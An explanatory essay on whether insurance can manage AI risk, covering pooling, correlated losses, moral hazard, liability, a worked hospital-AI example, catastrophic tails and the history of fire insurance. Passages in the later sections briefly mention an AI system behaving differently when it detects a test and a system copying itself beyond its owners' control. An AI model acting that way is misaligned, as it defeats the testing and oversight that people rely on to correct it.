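# Insurance as a model for managing AI risk

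## How insurance works and what accepting a risk means

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a payment in advance, called the premium, and promises to pay for a specified loss if it occurs. Households insure against fire, drivers against injuries they may cause, and companies against lawsuits. A policy changes who pays for a loss, and sometimes also how likely the loss is. In recent years, lawyers, economists and insurers have asked whether insurance could help manage the dangers of artificial intelligence. It would be a middle course between keeping AI systems out of use until someone proves them safe and using them with no provision for the harm they may do.

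Anyone who faces a risk can avoid it, reduce it, transfer it to somebody else or keep it. For example, a company might consider letting an AI coding agent, a program that writes and installs software changes largely by itself, work on its customer ordering system. The company can avoid the risk of a ruinous bug by not using the agent, but then it loses whatever the agent would have saved. It can reduce the risk by having engineers check each change. It can transfer the risk by buying insurance, or keep it and pay for any breakdown out of its own funds. IRMI, a reference publisher for the insurance trade, uses the same four responses, and an open textbook, eCampusOntario's *Risk Treatment Techniques for the Enterprise-Wide Risk Management Process*, adds a fifth, exploiting a risk for gain. According to the textbook chapter O'Reilly's *Techniques for Managing Risk*, risk managers typically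 combine several techniques for each thing that could go wrong.

An insurance policy combines accepting, transferring and reducing risk. The buyer bears losses below the deductible and above the policy's limit. The insurer covers what lies between, and usually sets conditions that make a claim less likely, such as a sprinkler system or a second engineer's signature. Avoidance occurs only when the insurer refuses coverage or charges so much that the buyer gives up the activity.

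Risk managers often use "accept" to mean "keep", and a company can keep a risk without noticing it. IRMI warns of exposures that a firm has "passively inherited". But to accept a risk through insurance, someone has to estimate it, price it, set conditions, and have the money ready when the loss comes.

### Pooling

An insurer can't predict whether a particular house will burn down, but it can promise to pay if it does because it covers many houses. Suppose it covers 1,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. It should expect 10 fires. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of houses and *p* is the chance of fire. That is about 3 here, so a year with 7 or 13 fires is ordinary and a year with 20 is rare. With 100,000 houses, the insurer should expect 1,000 fires,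 with a standard deviation of about 31. The expected number of fires is 100 times larger but the standard deviation is only 10 times larger, so the typical error falls from 31% of the average to 3%.

All of this assumes that the fires are independent. If the houses instead share a dry forest, a fire at one raises the odds of a fire next door. Statisticians measure this link by a correlation, which is 0 when the houses burn independently and 1 when they always burn together. With a correlation ρ between every pair of houses, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) becomes *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 10 for 1,000 houses, and from 31 to about 995 for 100,000 houses, which is almost as large as the expected number of fires. Adding houses therefore barely reduces the risk relative to the expected number of fires.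 Losses that strike many policyholders at once from one cause are called correlated losses, and pooling does not even them out.

Merced Property & Casualty, a small Californian insurer founded in 1906, failed after the Camp Fire destroyed thousands of homes in the town of Paradise in November 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurer Merced went belly up after Camp fire* (2018) reported that Merced had about $23 million in assets and expected claims of up to $64 million in Paradise. It had been willing to write policies there when some other insurers had cut back because of the fire risk. State regulators took the company over, and an association that pays the claims of failed insurers covered Merced's, up to $500,000 per claim. Larger insurers were less exposed to a single fire, but only because the houses they insured were spread across the state.

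### What goes into a premium

The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for the people who calculate insurance prices, defines a rate in its statement of principles as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs" (CAS, 1988). Those costs include claims, the expense of settling them, the insurer's running expenses and the cost of capital. Capital is the money an insurer holds against bad years. Its owners could have invested it elsewhere, so they want a return on it, which policyholders pay.

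In a hypothetical example, each house is worth $200,000 and has a 1% chance of total loss each year, so the expected loss is $2,000 a year. Expenses are $600. The insurer holds enough capital to survive a year three standard deviations worse than average, and investors want an extra 10% return a year for tying up that capital.

| Pool | Expected fires | Standard deviation | Capital per house | Premium |
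|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 houses, independent | 10 | 3 | $1,888 | $2,789 |
| 100,000 houses, independent | 1,000 | 31 | $189 | $2,619 |
| 1,000 houses, correlation 0.01 | 10 | 10 | $6,259 | $3,226 |
| 100,000 houses, correlation 0.01 | 1,000 | 995 | $5,973 | $3,197 |

The expected loss is $2,000 in every row. In the large pool of independent houses, the charge for capital is about $19 a house, and a slight correlation raises it to nearly $600. Using three standard deviations understates the risk in the correlated pools, whose worst years can be far worse than that. Insurers track results with the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. It would average about 76% in the large independent pool, while a year with 20 fires would raise it to 143% in the small one.

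Pooling does not protect an insurer against the possibility that the 1% estimate is wrong. If the true chance is 1.2%, the insurer of 100,000 houses will see about 1,200 fires in an average year, more than six standard deviations above the 1,000 it planned for, and the shortfall will recur until it raises the price. CAS therefore separates a charge for random variation, which goes into the profit margin, from a charge for systematic variation between estimated and expected costs, which goes into a contingency provision. Insurers usually guard against a bad estimate with data. When one customer's record is too thin to support a price, actuaries use the records of similar customers, and must choose between a narrow group that closely resembles the customer and a broad group with enough claims to give a reliable estimate.

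A policy's terms determine how much of the loss the premium has to cover. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a named kind of loss that the policy doesn't cover. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, partly because, as *Managing Portfolios of Insurable Risks* observes, a large calamity can bring in many claims at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 houses in one town might keep the first $4 million of a year's claims and pay a reinsurer to cover the next $30 million. The reinsurer pools this risk with similar risks from towns on other continents. Like the insurer's own pooling, this depends on the losses being independent.

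### Moral hazard and adverse selection

The chance of fire, treated so far as fixed, depends on how careful the owner is, and an owner with full cover has less to lose. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss.

The damage moral hazard does depends on what the insurer can observe, as Shavell showed with an example in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). A business has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, for which it would be liable. A $1,000 precaution would cut the chance to 7%, reducing expected harm by $3,000. Premiums equal expected claims. If the insurer can observe the precaution, it charges $7,000 for full cover with it and $10,000 without it, so the business spends $1,000 on the precaution to save $3,000 in premiums. If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, a fully insured business gains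 nothing by taking it, so it skips the precaution and pays the $10,000 premium.

Partial cover can solve this problem. If the insurer sells only $60,000 of cover, the business has $40,000 of its own at stake. A three-point drop in the chance of losing that money is worth $1,200, so the business takes the $1,000 precaution even though the insurer can't see it. The insurer expects this and charges 7% of $60,000, or $4,200. (A business that cared only about averages would stop taking the precaution once its cover passed about $66,700.) However, the business remains exposed to a $40,000 loss it would have preferred to insure, and some precautions would require more exposure than any buyer wants.

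Adverse selection, which arises before the policy starts, is the tendency of people with the worst risks to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from others. Suppose half of the houses have an expected loss of $1,000 a year and the other half $3,000, and the insurer charges every owner the average of $2,000. Owners of the safer houses may decide the price is too high and leave. The insurer then expects to lose $1,000 a year on each remaining house. Siegelman (2004) describes the same result, though he calls the threat exaggerated in his essay's title. One reason to agree with him is that cautious people tend both to buy insurance and to take care, so some pools have lower risk than average.

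Insurers have several answers to both problems:

- A deductible leaves the buyer with something to lose. It also sorts customers when the insurer offers a choice, as a passage from *The Economist* that Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, reproduces explains for car insurance: safe drivers will take a large deductible for a lower price, and risky ones, who expect to claim, will pay more to avoid it.
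- Risk-based prices charge more to those likelier to claim, and so reward precautions that the insurer can verify.
- Inspection tells the insurer what it is covering, before the sale or during the policy.
- Conditions oblige the policyholder to take stated precautions if the cover is to stand.
- Refusal remains when no price seems adequate, although the refused customer may simply go to a less careful insurer.

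Insurers also advise clients on preventing losses. Baker and Swedloff (2013) point out in *Regulation by Liability Insurance* that an insurer pays the claim if its advice fails, whereas a consultant loses little unless the client can prove negligence.

Insurers do not always use these tools, even when their own money is at stake. Baker and Swedloff review research on the policies that protect the directors and officers of American public companies against shareholder lawsuits. Prices varied only modestly with risk, and insurers neither gave discounts for particular precautions nor required any as a condition of cover. One veteran of the business recalled preparing detailed safety recommendations for a customer, who sent them back because it did not want them in its files. The researchers attribute this to executives, who buy the cover with shareholders' money and do not want an insurer supervising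 them. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are more hopeful, arguing that insurers' skill at gathering information could let them regulate safety better than government in some fields. Their view can be right alongside the research on directors' policies, since the fields differ.

### One's own losses and harm to others

A fire policy on a house is first-party insurance: it pays for the policyholder's own loss. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people for which the policyholder is legally responsible. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, has an example that involves both kinds, and it is the coding agent again. One firm uses an agent that another firm built, and the agent introduces a bug that shuts systems down widely. The user's lost sales are a first-party loss. Claims by the user's customers against the user fall under its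 liability cover, and if the user can hold the developer responsible, that claim falls under the developer's. (Should many firms run the same agent, the bug may reach all of them at once, like the fire in Paradise.)

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, says moral hazard is usually worse in liability insurance than in property insurance. A homeowner with full fire cover still has a reason to prevent fires because they could be hurt in one, but a firm whose accidents hurt strangers doesn't have that personal reason to be careful.

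Lawmakers once saw this as a reason to do without liability insurance. It would have seemed immoral in the early nineteenth century, and the Soviet Union banned it. Today, Shavell notes, it covers over 90% of what American injurers pay under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. In 1990, liability insurers paid about $61 billion of the $65 billion total.

Liability insurance covers only harm for which the policyholder is legally liable. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful, so its premium reflects all the harm it is expected to cause. A shipping company pays more for each additional cargo of oil, which gives it a reason to ship less as well as to ship carefully. Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so victims bear the harm that careful firms cause, and liability premiums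 don't reflect it. The same is true of harm that nobody can trace to its source or that is too expensive to sue over. Most general liability policies also exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, so insurance helps with accidents but offers little against deliberate attacks.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Even a clear legal duty to pay gives such a firm too little reason to prevent that harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that care, and *L* the harm. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But an injurer with assets *y* smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it is strictly liable and cares only about average costs, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead,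 and so spends too little on care.

Suppose the business in the earlier example has only $20,000 in assets. The $1,000 precaution still prevents $3,000 of expected harm, but it is worth only 3% of $20,000, or $600, to the owner, so the owner skips it. The owner has little reason to buy full insurance either, because it would cost $10,000 and four fifths of that would cover harm the business could not have paid for itself. Limited assets also distort the choice of activity. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of the loss would fall on others.

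The negligence rule reduces the problem in one respect. If the law requires only this precaution, a business that takes it is not liable for any harm that still occurs. Avoiding a 10% chance of losing $20,000 is worth $2,000, so the business spends $1,000 on the precaution. Victims still face a 7% chance of harm, for which they would not be compensated.

Lawmakers can require such firms to buy cover. The firm must then pay a premium that reflects the whole expected harm, including the part beyond its assets, and will stay out of the activity if the premium makes it unprofitable. The firm's care again depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can check precautions, it will base the premium on them, and the firm will take them. If it cannot, compulsory full cover removes the firm's last incentive to take care, the fear of losing its own assets. Shavell imagines a utility worth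 $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. Because the policy protects the utility's own $200 million, it might cut back on safety inspections and staff training that its insurer cannot see.

One alternative is to let only firms with large assets into the business. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this can shut out firms that should be allowed in. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage at worst but only $100,000 on average, and a small firm willing to pay that $100,000 would fail a $2 million asset test. The practical evidence comes mostly from pollution. Trout finds strong support there for the judgment-proof effect, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, bankruptcy and insurance as evidence that compulsory cover can improve outcomes. Direct safety rules are another option and need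 no insurer. But a firm that obeys the rules pays nothing for accidents that still happen, so it has reason to take on more of the dangerous work than it would if it bore the losses.

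## The argument for accepting AI risk at a price

In their July 2025 essay "Underwriting Superintelligence", Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang call on insurers to do for AI what they believe insurers did for fire, electricity and cars. Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, but most of the argument also applies to the AI agents that companies already use. The authors think China may dominate the century if Western countries slow down alone. They also think that racing ahead carelessly may lead to an accident that turns the public against AI, as accidents did with nuclear power.

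The argument begins with who loses money. An insurer that has promised to pay for an AI system's failures loses money when the system fails, so it wants fewer failures. It works out which precautions help and writes them into a standard. A vendor could claim to meet the standard without doing so, and the insurer therefore demands an audit, in which testers try to make the system leak data, invent facts or take dangerous actions. Systems that do well get better terms. Vendors then have a financial reason to improve, and customers who can't judge an AI system themselves know that somebody with money at stake has examined it. More of them buy, and the claims from a larger business show the insurer where its standard is weak. Kvist compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags when he spoke to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

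*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives several reasons why an insurer would care more about safety than the company that built the system. Developers are racing for an enormous market, and each pays the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the results. An accident at one company would discredit all of them, yet each would rather leave prevention to the others. A large enough disaster would also leave a developer unable to pay the damages it owed. An insurer that covers most of the industry gains from every accident it prevents, just as a fire insurer that covers a whole street gains when one owner builds in brick.

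The argument's weak point is that insurers want fewer claims, which doesn't always mean less harm. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make firms safer, and research on directors' policies, where insurers rarely rewarded precautions, supports their doubt. In reply, Trout concedes that a liability insurer can cut its losses more reliably by spending on lawyers than on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because a written report might have become evidence of negligence. Trout says the law must assign liability clearly and force companies to disclose incidents, so the argument doesn't rely on the insurance market alone.

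The essay recommends products that its writers sell. They founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched that same month with $15 million from investors. AIUC tests AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, issues certificates and sells the insurance. Trout works there too, although he finished his research before he joined. Kvist told Goldman that he expected a $500 billion market by 2030. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) cites a forecast from the Deloitte Center for Financial Services of at most $4.8 billion in AI premiums by 2032, about a hundredth as much.

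In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings drifted upwards. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any bad agent they certified. This does distinguish AIUC from a rating agency, but how much depends on the share of each loss that AIUC keeps rather than passes to its insurance partners. In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Kvist himself names the rating agency Moody's as an example of how private companies can fail at governance.

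### Forbidding AI, or using it without a price

In the same interview, Kvist rejects the split between "doomers", who fear AI will destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want it built as fast as possible. Both positions can be argued more strongly than those labels suggest.

One position is that nobody should use a dangerous AI system until its makers have shown it to be safe. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the biggest AI companies are explicitly trying to build it and that today's chatbots are a stepping stone. If they succeed and lose control of it, there may be no second attempt, and insurance depends on second attempts because insurers adjust their prices by learning from past claims. Delay would forgo only the benefits of the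 years spent waiting, since the technology will still be there later. The makers also know most about their systems and profit from them, so it seems fair to require them to produce the evidence, as regulators already do with the makers of new medicines.

A ban on AI until it is "safe" would be permanent if "safe" meant free of errors. Michael von Gablenz, who runs AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re, told Newsmax that no technical measure can fully prevent errors in a statistical model. A workable ban needs a threshold, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster, and someone has to estimate that chance, as an insurer would. Delay also leads to deaths if the technology would have saved lives.

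The opposite position is to deploy AI and deal with failures as they come. Most failures are small and reversible, and people find them faster by using a product than by testing it. Courts and unhappy customers already punish companies for bad products. A premium for a risk with no history is a guess plus a safety margin, and a bad guess can make a good product unviable, particularly one from a small company that can't cover its own losses. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot that recommends films, but much less so when the harm falls on strangers and the company responsible can't pay.

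It is also close to how businesses use AI now. In July 2026, AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in silent cover (policies that neither mention nor exclude AI), and that insurers had not priced most of it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reported the estimate and industry complaints that such warnings help sell new policies.

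Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that we don't have to choose between progress and security. Their example of ChatGPT is a good one, because the training methods that made it easier to steer also made it more useful. But some precautions add expense without making a system more useful, and sometimes the safest course is to use a system less.

### A hospital's decision

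Suppose a hospital can buy an AI tool that suggests diagnoses and drug doses. The tool brings $10 million a year in better treatment and saved staff time, and its ordinary errors cost $2 million a year. It also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion failure, perhaps a dosing fault that nobody notices for weeks. That failure has an expected cost of $1 million a year, so the tool's expected net benefit is $7 million a year.

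An uninsured hospital with $300 million in assets is judgment-proof against such a failure. The tail (the rare, very large loss) costs it only $0.3 million a year, and its patients bear the rest. Suppose the law requires full cover, and one insurer covers 100 such hospitals. The insurer must hold enough capital to pay every claim in all but 1 year in 2,000, and investors charge 8% a year for that capital.

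If the failures are independent, the chance of at least two in one year is about 1 in 216, which is too high to leave uncovered. The chance of three or more is about 1 in 6,650, which the insurer can ignore under the rule. The insurer therefore needs $2 billion, enough to cover two failures. The charge on that sum is $160 million, or $1.6 million per hospital. Adding the expected loss of $1 million brings the cost of the tail to $2.6 million per hospital. The tool is worth $8 million to each hospital after ordinary errors, so each gains $5.4 million by deploying it and does so.

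Now suppose that all 100 hospitals use the same model, and that when it fails, it fails at all of them at once. Each hospital still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure and an expected loss of $1 million. But the insurer now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 billion, and the solvency rule requires it to hold that full amount in capital. The capital charge is $8 billion a year, or $80 million per hospital. With the expected loss added, covering the tail costs each hospital $81 million, which none will pay for a tool worth $8 million.

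The hospitals could also divide themselves equally among several models that fail independently of one another:

| Models in use | Capital needed | Cost of the tail per hospital | Left for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $81 million | −$73 million |
| 10 | $10 billion | $9 million | −$1 million |
| 20 | $5 billion | $5 million | $3 million |
| 100 | $2 billion | $2.6 million | $5.4 million |

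(The insurer could also pay claims out of the premiums themselves. Counting them would lower the cost of the tail to about $2.4 million with 100 models and $75 million with one.)

A hospital choosing alone has no reason to avoid the most popular model. A premium that reflects correlated losses gives it a reason, and once hospitals are spread across 20 models, the tool becomes worth deploying. A ban stops the tool however many models hospitals use, and unpriced deployment lets them all use the same one. The benefit of spreading out depends on the models being independent, though. Twenty products built on the same underlying model would count as one model, which is the case in the table's first row.

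Hospitals could also buy less cover. With one shared model, the whole $8 million would buy each hospital a policy limit of about $99 million, a tenth of the possible loss. Patients would still be exposed to most of the rest. A real hospital might find no cover at all for such a tool. Newsmax reports that the specialist insurer Armilla turns down anything related to medical diagnostics.

A low premium can also hide the risk that the insurer won't be able to pay. If the shared model had a 1-in-2,500 chance of failing, the insurer could satisfy the 1-in-2,000 rule while holding no capital against that failure. It would charge $0.4 million a year and every hospital would deploy the model, but if the model failed, the insurer would go bankrupt and leave the claims unpaid. A buyer or regulator therefore has to check the insurer's capital as well as its price.

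### Prudence or market failure

When all 100 hospitals share one model, the premium stops a project with a total expected benefit of $700 million a year. Whether it should do so depends on why the capital is so expensive.

The case for prudence is that the capital charge buys certainty that money will be there after the disaster. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $100 billion loss has an expected cost of $100 million a year, but the actual loss is zero in 999 years out of 1,000. In the other year, thousands of people have claims that somebody must meet. A society that accepted 50 unrelated projects of this kind could expect one such disaster about every 20 years. If investors won't put up the money at a price the hospitals can afford, hospitals that go ahead anyway leave patients to bear the losses.

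An 8% charge looks high for this risk. An investor who puts $100 into the pool loses an average of 10 cents a year, which the premium already covers, and receives another $8 for taking the risk. If a failure at the hospitals were unrelated to the rest of the economy, investors who each held a small share of the risk should accept far less. At a charge of 0.7%, the tail would cost $8 million and the hospitals would break even. The charge might stay at 8% because investors cannot check what the insurer tells them about an unfamiliar technology, or because nobody has organised a pool that large. Stopping the project for either reason is a market failure, because society could afford the project and would gain from it. In the United States, $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of annual output, and the government can borrow that much after the event instead of holding it in advance.

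This is the reasoning behind a government backstop. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare one for catastrophic, correlated AI losses, modelled on the American law on nuclear accidents. "Underwriting Superintelligence" proposes that private insurers cover the first $10 billion or more and the government cover losses above that. It argues that somebody always bears the risk, and that insurers will manage it only if they bear a large part of it.

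A government backstop can also keep prices from reflecting the added risk when many hospitals use the same model. If the government charged each hospital its expected loss of $1 million, hospitals would pay the same whether they all used one model or were split among 20, so the price would give them no reason to choose different models. To avoid this, the government would have to charge more for models with a larger market share.

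AIUC's July 2026 report put the direct damage of an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion, as in the shared-model case. According to PYMNTS, it put the wider fallout in the trillions if insurers withdrew, businesses lost interest in AI and investors fled. Investors in the pool would then lose money just as their other holdings fell, so they would be right to demand a high return. The prudence reading is therefore stronger if an AI failure harms the wider economy, and the market-failure reading is stronger if the damage stays inside hospitals.

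### Deaths, and people who never agreed

So far the example has treated harm as a sum of money. Suppose instead that the $1 billion stands for 100 deaths at $10 million each, somewhat below the value that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. These values come from the payment people accept for small risks, such as extra wages in dangerous jobs. They don't measure what a person would accept in exchange for certain death. The insurer can compensate only the families of the people who die.

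The same valuation can also favour the tool. If the $10 million benefit consists of one life saved per hospital each year, then 100 hospitals save 100 people a year and lose 20 to ordinary errors. A shared failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people, which averages 10 deaths a year. Refusing the tool would therefore mean 70 more deaths a year on average, and these count even for someone who believes that no money can make up for a death.

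This arithmetic doesn't fully answer the objection. Many people would think a disaster that killed 10,000 at once was worse than the same number of scattered deaths, because it could overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in medicine. It might also kill people the tool hadn't helped. A premium reflects neither concern unless the law makes somebody pay for it. Courts often compensate families for their own losses, such as income, but award little or nothing for the life itself, so a liability premium would understate the harm even if the insurer estimated every probability correctly. Some proposals would charge developers separately for harm that no policy can cover.

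Consent is a separate problem, because a right to compensation after harm is not the same as permission beforehand, particularly when someone else made the profits. A patient could in principle refuse the tool, but a person who caught a disease that terrorists had designed with AI would have had no chance to refuse the risk. The insurer and the policyholder would have agreed on a price for that risk without the victim's involvement.

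The usual reply is that people impose risks on strangers all the time. If drivers needed every pedestrian's consent, nobody could drive. Societies let legislatures decide which risks are acceptable, and they require compensation when things go wrong. This answers the objection for driving, because a legislature has permitted it and set its rules, but it does not justify a company imposing a risk merely because it has bought insurance. No government would let a private laboratory develop a pandemic weapon just because the laboratory held a fairly priced policy. Insurance can help manage a risk that the public has agreed to run, but someone other than the insurer and its customer has to decide whether to run it.

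### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The hospital's decision assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. If the true chance is above 1 in 125, the expected cost of failure exceeds $8 million, and the tool does more harm than good even before counting the cost of capital. An insurer would need a way to estimate the true chance.

One way to show that the yearly chance of failure is low is to observe the tool in use. Being 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 years of use without a failure. One hundred hospitals with independent tools would supply that in 30 years. But if they all share one model that fails everywhere at once, a year of use at all 100 counts as one observation, and the wait is 3,000 years. Correlation therefore makes capital more expensive and data scarcer, and the developer would replace the model long before enough data came in.

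Trout thinks the usual complaint about missing data is misleading, because every new risk begins without any. AI has an advantage over nuclear power, since testers can attack a live system cheaply and as often as they like. Such testing should reveal ordinary errors, which appear in a few thousand trials. It works less well for a failure that needs an unusual combination of circumstances, or for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. In an article with two of AIUC's founders, Trout admits that sophisticated risk modelling for the most advanced AI systems is still missing.

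He also makes a more modest argument that doesn't require accurate prices for each system. Even if the insurer knows only how large a company is and how widely it has deployed AI, the company's premiums will still rise as it deploys more, which restrains it a little. The insurer must still set the average premium correctly across the industry. Cyber insurers have done this, but they see claims every year. A catastrophe insurer could collect premiums for decades without learning whether its average was too low by a factor of ten.

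Trout accepts that pooling does little for such risks. He argues that insurers should cover them anyway, because an insurer with a great deal to lose will study how a disaster might happen and require safeguards, and he credits nuclear insurers with doing this well from little data. The premium then pays for inspection by a company with its own money at stake, instead of reflecting past losses. That inspection is still useful, but it can be wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that insurability is "trending the wrong way" because the capabilities of AI agents appear to be outpacing their reliability. This trend makes inspection more valuable but also more difficult.

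### Ruin and fat tails

The example also assumes that the failure costs exactly $1 billion. If instead a failure costs at least $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in size is ten times less likely, then the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion is 1 in 10,000, the chance of one above $100 billion is 1 in 100,000, and so on. A policy with a limit of $1 billion then has an expected cost of $1 million. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds about $2.3 million, so the expected cost is $7.9 million with a limit of $1 trillion and $10.2 million with a limit of $10 trillion. The tool is worth deploying if the insurer counts losses only up to $1 trillion, but not if it counts them up to $10 trillion. With no limit, the expected loss is infinite.

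*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) derives a related result known as the dismal theorem. It combines ignorance about rare events with the fact that an extra dollar matters more to a poorer person. If shocks follow a bell curve of known width, the probability of a shock falls very fast as its size grows. But the width can only be estimated from past data, and a forecaster who allows for every width that fits the data gets a distribution in which extremes are much more likely. Weitzman calls a distribution's tail fat when the probability falls more slowly than exponentially as shocks grow.

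If a disaster reduces consumption to a fraction *e*^(−*z*) of today's level, so that a larger *z* means a worse disaster, then in the standard model an extra dollar is worth *e*^(η*z*) times what it is worth today, where η measures aversion to risk. The expected value of a dollar set aside for the disaster is the sum of *e*^(η*z*) over all values of *z*, each weighted by its probability. This sum is finite if *z* follows a bell curve of known width, because the probability shrinks faster than *e*^(η*z*) grows. If the distribution has a fat tail, the probability shrinks more slowly than *e*^(η*z*) grows, and the sum is infinite. Taken literally, an infinite value would mean giving up almost everything now to have slightly more in the worst case.

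Weitzman got a finite answer by putting a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as agencies put a value on a life. The answer depends heavily on that value and on how far into the tail of the probability distribution the analyst looks. His illustration assumed a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called "wildly uncertain". When he wrote that "catastrophe insurance" would dominate such decisions, he meant spending to make a disaster less likely, not a policy that pays claims afterwards.

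BSI Economics' *Why should economists pay attention to extreme climate change scenarios?* presents Weitzman's theorem as an argument for a general precautionary principle, which would favour banning a technology until someone shows it is safe. William Nordhaus, however, argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are strongly averse to risk and society cannot learn and act in time. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if the harm from losing the last of one's consumption is finite, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. Other critics objected that Weitzman based his temperature estimates on the assumption that governments would do nothing as the planet heated.

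Weitzman answered Nordhaus within weeks, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and two years later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical model (Weitzman 2011). That seems the right way to read the theorem. Capping the harm makes the sum finite, but the answer depends on the cap, and no data exist for choosing it. The critics are right that an infinite sum can't guide a decision. It would apply equally to engineered diseases or asteroid strikes, and a ban on AI might leave the world less able to prevent either, so allowing AI and banning it could both carry an infinite loss.

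Nordhaus's condition about learning in time matters most for AI. Doctors can switch off a dosing tool when patients fall ill, and the harm it can do is serious but limited. A system that copied itself beyond its owners' control might leave no time to respond. Even a small annual risk of irreversible disaster adds up. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of disaster within a century is about 10%. An insurer can recover from a bad year with income from other years and other customers, but people would have no similar way to recover from such a disaster, however much they had profited before it.

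Insurance cannot cover human extinction. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would carry a premium of $80 billion before any charge for capital. No insurer could hold enough capital to pay the claims, and no one would survive to collect. "Underwriting Superintelligence" agrees that existential losses are uninsurable, but argues that insurers can cover smaller catastrophes, and that the audits and standards they impose for that purpose will also lower the risk of extinction. This is plausible where both risks have the same cause, such as poor security around a powerful model, but less so where extinction would require something that no smaller accident resembles. An insurer's losses are also limited to its capital. An insurer with $10 billion would lose all of it in either a $20 billion disaster or an extinction, so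 its owners have no financial reason to spend more on preventing extinction than on preventing the smaller disaster.

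## Fire, boilers, electricity and cars

Kvist, Dattani and Wang base their case for insuring AI partly on their belief that insurers reduced the dangers of fire, electricity and cars. Accidents in each area did become rarer after insurers took an interest. But water mains, stronger steel, new laws and better hospitals arrived over the same decades, so the credit insurers deserve depends on how much of the improvement those other causes explain.

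### Fire

Benjamin Franklin and other Philadelphians founded the Philadelphia Contributionship in 1752. It was a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as the historian Dalit Baranoff notes. Its surveyors examined each house before insuring it, and it charged more for riskier buildings and eventually refused to insure wooden ones. In 1781 the members stopped covering houses with trees in front, because the trees got in firefighters' way. Owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival mutual three years later, with a green tree as its symbol.

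The company gave people who wanted insurance a reason to build in brick, but its effect on fires in Philadelphia was probably small. Franklin had organised a volunteer fire brigade 16 years earlier, and much of the city was already brick. An insurer that refuses to insure wooden houses will also have few claims, even if it doesn't reduce the number of fires in the city.

Fire insurers soon opened in other cities, and some worked to prevent fires. According to Financial History (2011), insurers before the Civil War gave discounts to owners who employed a night watchman. According to the NYC Fire Museum, New York insurers formed a patrol in 1835 to limit the damage at fires, and in 1854 they paid the city's first fire marshal. Yet great fires kept bankrupting whole groups of insurers, as Baranoff describes in *Shaped by Risk*. The survivors protected themselves by cooperating with one another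 and by spreading their policies over more places, though spreading policies did not make buildings safer. *Flightless Phoenix* (Norris, 1987) found that towns in Canada adopted insurance before they had effective ways to contain fires.

Insurers had a financial reason to put up with this. If an insurer keeps 10% of its premiums as profit, it earns $10 million when claims and expenses come to $90 million, and $20 million when they come to $180 million. The sociologist Marc Schneiberg told the Richmond Fed that fire insurers "really didn't care" about high average losses as long as they could raise premiums to match. Critics at the time said insurers made cities more dangerous by charging the same rates for safe and unsafe buildings.

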